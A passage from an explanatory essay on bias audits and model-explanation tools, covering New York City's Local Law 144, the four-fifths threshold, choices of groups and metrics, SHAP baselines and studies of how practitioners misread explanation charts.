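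The result for habit is less informative than it looks. Habit here means a learned tendency to do something automatically, which develops only through frequent repetition, so habit scores and frequency of use come close to measuring the same thing. Because the survey took place at a single time, it cannot show which came first. Habit may explain why people keep using a toolkit, but not why they first used it.

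That also helps reconcile the two surveys. Suppose a bank's head of risk requires a bias report for every new model before its monthly review. The analyst runs the report each month and by the second year does it without thinking. In a survey, the analyst would score high on habit and truthfully say that colleagues' opinions don't affect the intention to use the tool, although the routine exists only because a manager imposed it. Voria and colleagues interpret their result as a sign that practitioners adopt toolkits on their own judgement. Their data fit that interpretation, but would also fit habits that began as a manager's requirement.

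If habit does keep audits going, then building them into a routine matters more than making them easy to find in a menu. Voria and colleagues similarly recommend integrating toolkits into daily work. Clarify's scheduled monitoring goes further because it runs automatically and nobody has to remember it, but people may also stop thinking about it.

A routine also depends on the vendor continuing to sell the product. AWS closed Clarify to new customers in July 2026. Existing customers can still use it, so a bank that set up hourly bias checks in 2023 can keep running them, but AWS does not plan to add features. AWS says only that it made the decision "after careful consideration", and it closed many other features on the same day, so the closure does not establish that few people were using Clarify.

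The list of replacements includes Bedrock Evaluations, a managed service for testing language models, but AWS states that it replaces only the part of Clarify that evaluated such models. It does not replace Clarify's bias detection or explanations for models like the bank's loan model. A new customer could therefore still get a ready-made test for its chat assistant, but not for its loan model.

### A law that requires the calculation

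Few of the practitioners in these surveys worked under a rule requiring a particular audit. Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, imposes such a rule on employers in New York City. It made the city the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). The law applies to software that scores, ranks or recommends people for hiring or promotion. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

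According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the minimum calculation covers sex, race or ethnicity, and the combinations of the two. The auditor divides the share of each group that the software selects by the share it selects from the most-selected group. The result is the impact ratio, which is the disparate impact ratio with that group as the reference.

The combinations can make a large difference. Suppose the software screens 100 white men, 100 white women, 100 Black men and 100 Black women, and selects 50 people from each of the first three groups but only 30 Black women. The calculations are:

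women compared with men = (80/200) ÷ (100/200) = 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80

Black compared with white candidates = (80/200) ÷ (100/200) = 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80

Black women compared with the most-selected group = 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.60

Auditing sex and race separately would produce two ratios exactly at the customary four-fifths mark and miss the much lower figure for Black women.

The method is less reliable for software that gives candidates a score instead of a yes or no. The auditor then compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores how scores are spread above and below the median. For example, if 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if the 20 highest scorers are all men and the employer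 interviews only those 20, no woman gets an interview. An earlier draft of the rules compared average scores, which Filippi and colleagues think has the same weakness.

The rules also don't specify whether the audit covers only the software or the whole hiring process. If an employer's software ranks men and women evenly but its recruiters then pick mostly men, the employer's ratio could be good or bad, depending on which stage the auditor chooses to measure.

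Because the auditor must be independent, an employer cannot comply just by running a tool on its own platform. But the arithmetic is simple enough to automate, and companies have started to do so. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe ITACA_144, a program from their auditing company, Eticas. They collected and analysed audits that others had carried out under the law, then adapted the company's broader auditing framework to the law's specific requirements. They raise several criticisms of the law, including of its metrics and the data it relies on, which may still be valid even though they have an interest in selling the product. The product also shows how a legal minimum can become a default, because an employer who buys software to comply has little reason to pay for tests that the law does not mention.

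### How many employers complied

Few audits have been published. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 audits in the first six months. For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators looked up 391 employers and recorded what a job applicant would find. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to candidates.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such software. Others may use it but have decided that the law does not cover them. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* says this decision is entirely up to the employer. An outsider who finds no report cannot tell which of these explanations applies, or whether the employer ran an audit and kept the result private.

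The duty to publish may even discourage audits. An employer that suspects its software favours men can commission an audit and post an embarrassing ratio on its website. It can also conclude that the law does not cover the software because its recruiters make the real decisions, and post nothing. Posting nothing costs less and, as long as nobody checks, is safer. No one has shown how many employers reasoned this way, but the law gives those with the worst results the strongest incentive to do so.

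Hardly anyone checked whether employers were complying with New York City's AI hiring law. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the law's enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the auditors made test calls to complain about hiring software, 75% were sent to the wrong place.

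*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post from an IT services company, gives further figures from the audit. It reports that the department received two complaints in two years, and that it reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, where the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17. These figures deserve some caution because the company sells services to worried employers.

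There were only two complaints in a city of more than eight million people, more likely because applicants didn't know there was anything to complain about than because they were content. A rejected candidate learns that software was involved mainly from the employer's notice, and the student investigators found notices at only 13 of 391 employers. An employer that ignored the law entirely was therefore among the least likely to attract a complaint. The bank's refused applicant faced the same difficulty, but here the city had relied on applicants' complaints to start enforcement.

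Enforcement may now become stricter. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. The department also has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, names algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

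That would probably lead to more audits, but it is much less certain to make hiring fairer, because Local Law 144 does not require employers to do anything about a disparity. An employer can decide before the audit to keep its software regardless of the result, publish an impact ratio of 0.60 for Black women on time, and still comply in full.

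## Setting up a bias audit: groups, metrics and thresholds

New York's law specifies most of an audit's set-up, including which groups to compare and which ratio to calculate. An analyst at a bank usually has no such instructions and has to choose the outcome, the groups, the metric, the threshold and the records to count. The software will produce a normal-looking report even if those choices don't suit the bank.

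The best evidence on how people make these choices is *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), a think-aloud study of practitioners who had met fairness problems at work but had never used a fairness toolkit. Each first spent 30 to 60 minutes building a model to help teachers decide who should get extra tutoring, using data on about 650 students at Portuguese secondary schools. In an hour-long session, they then explored Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 and applied one of them to their model. The eleven who finished worked with code libraries, so the study cannot show whether a platform's menus would have helped them, but a platform's customers face the same decisions.

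### The outcome

To set up a bias audit, the analyst must specify which outcome is favourable. For a loan, this is approval. The choice is less clear in the tutoring task, because students predicted to do badly get the extra help. If the analyst marks a high predicted grade as favourable and boys get fewer high predictions, the audit will report a bias against boys, even though they would receive more of the tutoring.

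Even for loans, the result can depend on whether the audit counts approvals or refusals. Suppose the bank approves 98% of men and 90% of women for a basic credit card. The ratio of approval rates is 0.92, above the usual pass mark of 0.80. But the bank refuses 10% of women and 2% of men, so women are five times as likely to be turned down. Tools usually count favourable outcomes, as the American hiring rule does, so the ratio is lenient when nearly everyone succeeds.

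Some models predict a quantity, such as an interest rate or a grade, so they have no yes-or-no outcomes to count. Seven of the participants had set up the tutoring task this way, as a regression problem. Five of them changed their problem to yes-or-no classification after finding that both toolkits supported it more. One switched from linear regression to a decision tree because Fairlearn's example notebook used one. Only two participants in the study objected to choosing the type of problem to suit the toolkit.

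Hardt and colleagues suggest a similar conversion for Clarify, in which the user picks one or more cut-offs and treats everything on one side as favourable. The choice of cut-off can create or hide a gap between groups. Suppose a model predicts grades of 8, 9, 11 and 12 for four girls and 6, 7, 13 and 14 for four boys. If tutoring goes to students below 10, two girls and two boys get it, and the audit finds no difference. If it goes to students below 8, two boys and no girls get it.

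Converting a numeric prediction into a yes-or-no one can be reasonable. A school with 50 tutoring places has to decide which students get one, so a yes-or-no model may be closer to the real decision than a predicted grade. In that case, the number of places should determine the cut-off.

### The groups

Nine of the eleven participants treated sex as a sensitive feature, and one said that checking it was "of course" the first step. For other features, they relied heavily on their own experience. A former teacher worried about the columns for parents' jobs, because teachers may judge a child by the parents' education. A data scientist in Sweden noted that datasets there rarely record race. Several wanted to ask experts in education or law before going further.

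Neither toolkit gave them much help at this stage, and later work suggests that the gap has persisted. *Technical AI Governance in Practice* (2025), which draws on interviews with 35 practitioners and a survey of more than 400 audit tools, finds that the tools mostly support evaluation and offer little help with the earlier work of discovering which harms to look for.

Most participants who identified a sensitive feature then made the same mistake. Seven of the nine tried to make their model fair by removing or ignoring features such as sex or address. "I'd rather just remove it before training", one said. None of the seven considered whether the remaining columns could stand in for the missing ones. (The paper's lists of participants do not quite match, since one of the seven does not appear among the nine, so the count may be off by one.)

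Researchers call this approach "fairness through unawareness". It fails because other inputs, called proxies, carry some of the same information. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply to the bank, and 400 of the women but only 50 of the men have taken a career break. A model that doesn't use sex as an input, but rejects everyone who has taken a break, approves 600 women and 950 men, a ratio of 0.63.

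Removing the column can even create the gap. Suppose that 40 of the 400 women with a career break would default, which is 10%, the same rate as among applicants without a break, and that 40 of the 50 men with a break would default. Without the sex column, the model assigns all 450 people with a break the same risk of 18%, because 80 of them would default. A bank that refuses anyone whose risk is above 15% would then refuse all 450, including 360 women who would have repaid. With the column, it would refuse only the 50 men and approve 1,000 women and 950 men.

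Discrimination law may forbid a lender to use sex as an input, even when this would help women. The lender can still keep the column in the data for the audit while leaving it out of the model. If an analyst deletes it from the file altogether, the problem remains but the audit can no longer find it. Deng and colleagues suggest that toolkits display a warning when users are about to make this kind of mistake. A platform could easily add one, since it can detect when nobody has selected a group column.

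The analyst also has to choose a comparison group. Clarify compares a group with everyone else, the American rule uses the group with the highest rate, and the formal definition in *Certifying and removing disparate impact* uses the majority group. Comparing with the majority can miss a disparity when a minority has the highest rate. If the bank approves 60% of a large group and 90% of a small one, the small group's ratio is 1.5. A test that flags only ratios below 0.80 passes the model, although the large group's approval rate is two-thirds of the small group's.

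Watkins, McKenna and Chen describe two fixes in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*. The software can calculate the ratio in both directions and report the lower result, here 0.67, or it can divide every group's rate by the highest rate. The second method also works with more than two groups.

They also point out that a court would ask which population to compare against. In a dispute over women firefighters in Brooklyn, it might be the women of Brooklyn or the women of all New York City, and some plaintiffs have lost because they chose too broad a population. The software uses the rows in the file, which for the bank are the people who applied. If a branch discourages some customers from applying at all, an audit of its decisions will miss those customers.

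### The metric

The simplest metrics compare approval rates between groups, as a ratio or a difference. They are useful to a lender mainly because they don't require knowing who would have repaid, which the lender never learns about the people it refused. Their main weakness is that any difference in approvals counts as a disparity, even if it reflects a real difference in ability to repay.

Error-based metrics, such as the equal opportunity difference, address that weakness and are closer to what many people mean by fair treatment, but they are only as reliable as the records of who was creditworthy. If past loan officers lent to women only when they were exceptionally safe borrowers, the records will contain few women of ordinary credit risk, and the metric will describe a group unlike the women who apply now.

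A third approach is to check whether another factor explains the gap. Hardt and colleagues give the example of admissions at Berkeley, where men were admitted at a higher rate overall although women did better within each department. This happened because women had applied more to departments that rejected most applicants. Clarify therefore offers a metric that compares groups within each category and then averages the results.

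The bank could have the same pattern. Suppose it approves 80% of applications for secured loans and 40% for unsecured ones, whoever applies. If 75 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women ask for secured loans, it approves:

men = (75 × 0.80) + (25 × 0.40) = 70

women = (25 × 0.80) + (75 × 0.40) = 50

The overall ratio is 0.71, but within each type of loan it is 1. Whether this clears the bank depends on why women apply for unsecured loans. If women choose these loans freely, the loan type is a reasonable explanation. If they own less property to offer as security, or if branch staff steer them, then adjusting for loan type removes the disparity the audit was meant to find. The user has to decide which factor to adjust for. Clarify's sample configuration file uses a column labelled A151, and the paper doesn't explain why.

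Samples like this matter because people copy them. In the think-aloud study, most participants pasted code from the tutorials, and only one tried to work out the implications of choosing a particular metric or sensitive feature. The session's time limit may have encouraged this, but participants said they would do the same at work, where they were also short of time. Copying code is normal among programmers and often harmless, since a routine for reading a file, for example, either works or doesn't. A fairness metric is riskier to copy because it will produce a result even on a dataset it doesn't suit.

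The example in the tutorial is therefore a default, like the preselected metrics in a menu, whether or not its writers intended one. The Chilean government's guidance for buying AI systems tells the public body making the purchase to determine suitable equity metrics itself rather than leave this to the vendor, according to *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a review of such guidance for the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group. This gives the decision to someone who knows what the system is for, though a small agency may know no more about metrics than the bank's analyst does.

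### The four-fifths threshold

Most software sets the threshold for a low ratio at 0.80, so a ratio of 0.75 would count as too low. This threshold comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal bodies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Department of Justice, adopted in 1978. The rule helped agencies with limited resources decide which employers to examine more closely. Kaye and Dixon report that in June 2023 the EEOC's chair still called it "a check" and one standard used at the start of an investigation.

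Watkins and colleagues argue that software has made this rule of thumb look like a legal verdict. "Disparate impact" is the name of a body of law and of a finding that a court or regulator can make under it, and computer scientists later gave the same name to a ratio.

To establish the legal finding, the person complaining has to show a disparity, normally with a test of statistical significance, and connect it to a particular practice. The employer can then defend the practice as a business necessity. A lender may also have to show that no less discriminatory model would have served its purposes. A ratio below 0.80 is neither necessary nor sufficient for the finding, and courts give more weight to significance tests.

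The paper traces how the regulation's wording changed in the software, which defines disparate impact as what federal agencies would generally treat as evidence of it. The software version also extends the rule from hiring to any yes-or-no decision about any two groups.

The documentation for Audit-AI, a library from the hiring company pymetrics, described 0.80 as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". Users of Aequitas, the University of Chicago toolkit, were told that an audit "will pass" if a group's figure was between 80% and 125% of the reference group's, for error rates as well as selection rates. This test can fail a small difference and pass a larger one. For example, false positive rates of 1% and 1.5% fail, although they are half a percentage point apart, while rates of 41% and 50% pass with a gap of nine points.

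In February 2022, six of the seven products in the survey, all but Fairlearn, suggested an 80% threshold. The paper warns that people had downloaded these toolkits at least 600,000 times, but its table attributes about 392,000 downloads to Fairlearn, which the paper praises for its care, and roughly 284,000 to the toolkits that suggested the threshold. The paper acknowledges that downloads are a crude measure of use.

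Leaving the 80% threshold out of Fairlearn did not always keep people from using it. People who have to report a pass or a fail will look for a threshold elsewhere if a toolkit doesn't recommend one. The paper mentions a data scientist who found no recommended threshold in Fairlearn, so took the 80% figure from AI Fairness 360, which has fewer warnings, and applied it.

The objection is a convincing criticism of how tools describe the threshold, but a weaker case against thresholds based on the size of a gap, because significance tests have the opposite weakness. If a lender approves 79.3% of 500,000 men and 79.0% of 500,000 women, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, yet the ratio is 0.996 and few people would call it serious. An audit needs both a significance test, to check whether chance could explain a gap, and the ratio, to measure the gap's size. A tool that reports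 only the ratio omits the significance test, which courts care about more.

The guidelines may soon be rescinded. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they "embrace an unconstitutional reading" of Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination. The department said the guidelines made employers liable for unequal results whatever their intent, and so pressured them to discriminate by race to avoid liability. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* reports that the federal government's personnel office removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring regulations on July 31. The EEOC's agenda projected final action on rescinding the guidelines for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review.

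Withdrawing the guidelines would not make disparate impact lawful. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep monitoring for it, because liability does not depend on the guidelines. But a tool that displays 0.80 as a legal standard would be citing guidance that its main author had withdrawn. The threshold is just a number in a settings file, so the withdrawal would not change it, and a customer who never knew where it came from would have no reason to reconsider it.

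The threshold has also spread into official advice on AI outside the United States. Kaye and Dixon examined 18 "AI governance tools", meaning guidance, questionnaires and software that governments and international bodies publish for assessing AI systems. They report that seven of the 18 mention, recommend or incorporate at least one method that researchers have shown to be faulty or unsuitable for the purpose. The methods are SHAP and LIME, two popular explanation techniques, and fairness measures based on the four-fifths rule.

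The headline figure overstates how widely the four-fifths rule has spread. The appendix shows that three of the seven, from Chile, India and the Inter-American Development Bank, are on the list only because of the explanation techniques. Of the other four, two are from Singapore, one is from the US Government Accountability Office and one is an OECD catalogue. Only one of the 18, from Singapore's monetary authority, names the rule directly.

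The list also counts bare mentions. It includes the Accountability Office because the office gives AI Fairness 360 as an example of guidance to consider, though someone who follows that advice could choose any of the toolkit's dozens of other metrics. Still, a co-author of the review told the International Association of Privacy Professionals, in *The well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*, that the rule was spreading around the world as "an easy automated way" to measure disparate impact.

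*Uncovering Areas for AI Governance Tools Refinement through Real-World Use Case Analysis* (Kaye, 2025), a follow-up study, compares how tools from Canada, Chile and Singapore have worked in practice. Its main conclusion is that some shortcomings may become visible only when people use a tool in context; this does not revise the 2023 figure. The think-aloud study supports this conclusion, because reading the toolkits' documentation would not have revealed that users would delete the sex column.

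### How many people to count

An audit can mislead if it covers too few people, even with a suitable outcome, group, metric and threshold. In Amazon's demonstration of Clarify, for example, Hardt and colleagues trained a model on a public dataset of 1,000 German credit applications and compared foreign workers with everyone else. The disparate impact ratio was 0.73 and the difference in approval rates was 0.27. They describe the ratio as "much below 1" and write that corrective steps can mitigate this bias before deployment.

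These two numbers are enough to work out both approval rates. If r is the rate in the reference group and f is the rate among foreign workers, then:

f ÷ r = 0.73 and r − f = 0.27

r − 0.73r = 0.27, so r = 1.00 and f = 0.73

The model approved everyone in the reference group. The report also gives a "class imbalance" of −0.94, which is the reference group's share of the data minus the foreign workers' share. Since the shares add up to 1, the reference group makes up 3% of the data and foreign workers 97%.

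The paper does not state how many applications were in the test data, so we calculated the counts below assuming a test set of 200, a fifth of the dataset. These counts reproduce the published figures for approvals, accuracy, recall and precision.

| | Reference group | Foreign workers |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 6 | 194 |
| Good credit, according to the records | 4 | 140 |
| Approved by the model | 6 | 142 |
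| Good credit and approved | 4 | 122 |

A test set of 100 or 400 with the same proportions would produce the same metrics, so the reference group could contain three people or twelve. Even the full dataset of 1,000 would contain only about 30 at those proportions.

Because the reference group has only six people, a single decision can change the result of the four-fifths test. If the model had refused one of them, the group's approval rate would have been 5/6 and the ratio 0.88, which passes. If the model had correctly refused the two who had poor credit, the ratio would have been 1.10, and the report would have shown a slightly higher approval rate for foreign workers.

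Chance could easily produce the original result. If the model's 148 approvals had gone to applicants chosen at random from the 200, all six people in the reference group would have been approved about 16% of the time. Fisher's exact test, one of the significance tests that Watkins and colleagues say courts commonly use, is based on this calculation. The customary cut-off is 5%, and 16% is well above it.

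The printed report contains two warning signs. One is the class imbalance of −0.94, which Hardt and colleagues notice but do not connect to the ratio. The other is an empty cell beside a metric that compares actual and predicted refusals. The cell is probably empty because calculating the metric would mean dividing by the number of people refused in the reference group, which was zero.

The report's developers wrote the example to show the product's screens, and nobody used this model to refuse a loan. But the example also teaches users how to read the report, and users tend to follow examples closely.

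Clarify's main protection against small samples, a confidence interval, would not have helped. The paper describes this interval only for monitoring live models. The tool calculates it by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples at random from the existing data, with repeats, and recalculating the metric each time. Because the model approved all six people in the reference group, every new sample also shows a 100% approval rate for that group. The interval therefore reflects only the variation among the 194 foreign workers, and runs from about 0.67 to 0.79. If the bank had set 0.80 as its lowest acceptable value, the tool would have raised an alert that appeared statistically reliable, even though the reference group contained only six people.

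IBM's watsonx.governance asks customers to set a minimum group size, a cruder safeguard that would have caught this. The customer still needs to know what minimum to choose. The bank needs about 250 people in each group to estimate an approval rate of around 80% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. A group that makes up 3% of applicants reaches that size after roughly 8,300 applications. Until then, somebody at the bank could read the group's files individually, which would take an afternoon for six people.

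## Running an explanation tool and reading its charts

An analyst who wants to know why the model rejected a particular applicant needs an explanation tool. Running the tool is easier than reading its chart. It has fewer settings than a bias audit, because the analyst doesn't have to choose groups, a metric or a threshold. The most important setting is the baseline, the reference case against which the tool compares each input, and Amazon's and Google's tools can fill it in if the customer leaves it blank.

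### Dividing a score among its inputs

The effect of one input often depends on the others, so there is no obvious way to decide how much each one contributed. Suppose the average applicant scores 60 on the bank's model, and an applicant with lower savings and a steadier job scores 50. If the analyst starts with the average applicant and changes only the savings, the score falls to 30. Changing only the job raises it to 70. The steadier job therefore adds 10 points for someone with average savings and 20 points for someone with low savings, and either figure could be taken as its contribution.

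Shapley values settle the matter by averaging over every order in which the inputs could change:

| Order of changes | Low savings | Steady job |
|---|---|---|
| Savings, then job | 60 to 30 = −30 | 30 to 50 = +20 |
| Job, then savings | 70 to 50 = −20 | 60 to 70 = +10 |
| Average | −25 | +15 |

The two contributions add up to −10, the gap between the average applicant's 60 and this applicant's 50. Three inputs would have six possible orders. For M inputs, the general formula is:

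contribution of input i = sum over every S of [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M!] × [f(S and i) − f(S)]

Here S is any set of inputs other than i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and f(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's values. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S change before input i.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known version of the method. Lundberg and Lee proved that if a tool explains a score by adding up contributions, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The contributions must add up to the actual score, an absent input must get zero, and an input's contribution must not fall when the model changes to give that input more effect. This is a good argument for Shapley values over other ways of dividing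 a score. But the proof assumes that someone has already chosen a baseline, which defines what an "absent" input means.

A contribution also differs from the effect of removing the input. Lundberg and Lee give the example of a sickness score that is 0 for a patient with neither fever nor cough, 5 with only one of them, and 2 with both. When a patient has both, the first symptom counted adds 5 and the second subtracts 3, so each symptom's Shapley value, its average over the two possible orders, is +1. Removing the fever would raise the score from 2 to 5, although a user who sees +1 beside "fever" might expect it to fall.

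### How KernelSHAP estimates the values

An exact calculation needs the model's score for every combination of inputs, and M inputs have 2 to the power of M combinations. For 50 inputs, a computer making a million predictions a second would need about 36 years to explain one applicant's score.

KernelSHAP, another of Lundberg and Lee's methods, uses a sample of the combinations. For each one, the software makes up an applicant with the real applicant's values for some inputs and the baseline's values for the rest. It runs the model on these made-up applicants and fits a linear regression to the scores, with each input coded as 1 for the real value and 0 for the baseline. The regression coefficients are the estimated Shapley values.

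The regression produces Shapley values only if it gives more weight to combinations with very few or nearly all of the real values. With ten inputs, a combination with one real value gets 70 times the weight of one with five.

Clarify's sample configuration file sets the number of artificial applicants at 3,000 for each decision. At that setting, explaining 100,000 decisions takes 300 million predictions. Most customers ran much smaller jobs, and Hardt and colleagues report that half of the explanation jobs finished within five minutes.

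KernelSHAP suits a platform because it needs only a model's inputs and scores, so it works on the many kinds of model Amazon's customers bring, including some built with their own in-house software. The engineers also cite the theory behind Shapley values and tests in which KernelSHAP did well against LIME, a rival method that fits a simple model to predictions near the case being explained.

Faster versions of SHAP exist for particular kinds of model, but Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that they "traded efficiency for wider applicability", so customers' jobs take more computing time. Amazon's demonstration on German credit data used a model made of decision trees, for which a faster version exists.

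The artificial applicants can also describe people who could not exist. If a 60-year-old has worked for 35 years and the baseline applicant is 30, some combinations will describe a 30-year-old with 35 years of work experience. KernelSHAP usually treats the inputs as independent, so it includes the model's scores for such people in the average. Those scores may be erratic, since the model's training data included no one like them.

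### The baseline

A small model shows how much depends on the baseline. It scores applicants as 2 × income + savings, both in thousands of dollars, and the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 100. An applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 10 scores 90, so the bank refuses the loan. With a formula this simple, an input's Shapley value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the baseline's:

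| Baseline | Income and savings | Income's contribution | Savings' contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all applicants | 50 and 5 | 2 × (40 − 50) = −20 | 10 − 5 = +5 |
| Average of refused applicants | 30 and 5 | 2 × (40 − 30) = +20 | 10 − 5 = +5 |
| Zero for everything | 0 and 0 | 2 × (40 − 0) = +80 | 10 − 0 = +10 |

Every row uses the same model and applicant, but income is the reason for the low score in the first row and a strength in the others. All three charts are correct. The first shows why the applicant scored 15 points less than the average applicant, and the second shows why they scored 25 points more than the average refused applicant. A clerk with only the second chart would have no reason for the refusal to give the applicant.

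AWS's *SHAP Baselines for Explainability* calls the choice of baseline "crucial". If a customer doesn't set one, Clarify calculates it from the data the customer has submitted, using K-means or K-prototypes, which group similar rows into clusters and find the centre of each. An analyst who submits only the month's refusals, because those are the decisions that need explaining, will therefore get a baseline made from refused applicants, as in the second row.

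On Google's platform, a customer who imports a custom-trained model can choose to add baselines. If they don't, Google Cloud uses zero for every input, as in the third row. Zero is a sensible baseline for missed payments but a strange one for age. With this default, an input that raises the score can never have a negative contribution, however little of it a person has. Google Cloud's *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI* warns that contributions and their interpretation might change significantly with the baseline, but this warning isn't on the page with the set-up instructions.

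Amazon requires customers to supply a baseline when they want explanations from a live model, according to AWS's *ClarifyShapConfig*. Batch jobs don't require one, and the many customers who got their explanations through Autopilot probably never saw the setting.

Choosing a baseline deliberately has risks too. AWS suggests that customers may want to compare a rejected college applicant with others from a similar background, and that they can set demographic attributes in the baseline to the applicant's own values. This focuses the chart on things the applicant could change, but it also makes the contribution of those demographic attributes exactly zero. If the bank used a female baseline to explain why it rejected a woman's application, the bar for sex would be zero even if the model took 30 points off every woman's score.

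### Who reads the charts

Hardt and colleagues list loan officers, customer service staff, compliance officers and the public among the people who want reasons for a lending decision. In practice, most users of explanation tools seem to be engineers. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed roughly thirty people at about twenty organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), after a separate round of interviews with data scientists who hoped to use explanations but didn't yet. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), a study of engineers who build news recommendation systems, still cites that work for the finding that engineers use these tools mainly to debug and develop models.

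Other people may get explanations second-hand. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) found that the meaning of interpretability depends on a practitioner's role and that colleagues negotiate it as a project progresses. If an engineer misreads a chart, a loan officer who relies on the engineer's account will probably repeat the mistake.

### What data scientists missed

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested whether data scientists could use these charts to find faults. They interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems they often ran into. They then built those problems into an exercise for eleven others, using American census data from 1994 and a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year.

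Five participants used the SHAP software library, which AWS describes as "the same engine" that Clarify uses. The other six used a generalised additive model, or GAM, which is easier to read because its score is a sum of curves, one for each input. Everyone got a printed tutorial.

| Problem | What participants saw | Noticed by (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Badly filled gaps | An age of 38, the average, for 10% of high earners | 4 |
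| Old data | A model from 1994 data, and a question about using it today | 10 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." as separate jobs | 1 |
| Repeated information | Education in two columns | 3 |
| Arbitrary bands | Weekly hours in bands such as 0–30 and 30–60 | 3 |
| Too little evidence | A request to improve the model from 20 of its mistakes | 8 |

Participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average, according to the paper (the counts in its table come to 2.6), even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. They rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

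The average also overstates how much the charts helped. Two of the six problems were questions about the limits of the evidence, and people could answer the one about old data without looking at a chart. These two account for 18 of the 29 successes. The other four were defects in the data, and the eleven participants found them in only 11 of 44 cases.

The false ages produced a sharp spike at 38 in the charts. One participant who saw it said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on the data, found that its result for age matched SHAP's, and gave the highest possible confidence rating. The results were bound to match because the test used the same faulty data as the model.

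Kaur and colleagues call this misuse, a term from automation research for relying on a tool too heavily. Two participants showed the opposite, disuse, which means neglecting a tool that could help. One objected that the software offered "a visualization" with no interpretation. The other couldn't tell how SHAP calculated its scores, noticed that the charts had different scales, and wanted to go back and check every earlier answer. That reaction was reasonable, and most of the participants who carried on were confused about the numbers in the same way.

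Some participants trusted the tool because other people did. One said, "I guess this is a publicly available tool... must be doing something right." Another said they did not fully grasp SHAP values, but called it "a pretty popular tool" and assumed its makers had a reason for showing them. Users may well place even more of this kind of trust in a chart inside a paid product from Amazon or Microsoft, though the study did not test that.

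### Charts with the wrong labels

The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw the ordinary charts, and the rest saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important and vice versa.

People who saw the rearranged charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they had taken in some of what the charts showed, but they were no less willing to deploy it. Across the whole survey, 18.3% of people rated the model's readiness low, 14.2% were neutral, and the remaining two-thirds or so thought it was ready. With around 100 people in each group, the survey could have missed a small drop in willingness, but probably not a large one.

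Few respondents mentioned suspecting the tool or the model. One, looking at a rearranged chart, explained that a college education, a civilian spouse and "white race" pointed to a high income, "which makes actual sense". Respondents could reasonably have decided that the charts were broken and the model was fine, since it was about 90% accurate whatever the labels on the charts, but few seem to have reasoned this way. The false ages were in the data for everybody, so those who approved the model after seeing the ordinary charts had also missed a fault.

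Very few people could describe what the charts showed. When asked what the score axis meant on a chart for a single prediction, 5.6% answered accurately, which would mean saying something like "how far this input moved the prediction away from the baseline". Another 16.4% were partly right, and 23.4% just repeated the label. The remaining 54.6% were wrong, often mistaking the scores for the model's predictions. On the two other kinds of chart, only 1.9% were accurate. The researchers acknowledge that it is hard to distinguish a rough understanding of such a chart from a deep one, so some people may have understood more than they wrote down.

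Some respondents also expected the tools to check for bias automatically, which neither can do. One concluded from the ordinary SHAP charts that the model was not much affected by "ethnicity or gender bias". A short bar for sex cannot establish that, because even a model that does not use sex as an input, and so has no bar for it, can reject far more women through proxies such as career breaks.

GAM users read their charts more accurately and with less mental effort than SHAP users, and the rearranged labels made GAM users more sceptical of the model. The models differed as well as the charts, because the GAM charts showed the model directly while the SHAP charts explained a more complicated one. The two models were almost equally accurate, so a lender with similar data might do better with a model that people can read directly than with a complicated one and an explanation tool. But a platform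 that wants to support every customer's model cannot require customers to choose a readable one.

Charts that are easier to read bring a different risk. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) reports that people are likely to misinterpret very easy-to-understand explanations, even true ones, because they assume things that the explanations leave unspecified.

### Those who used the charts well

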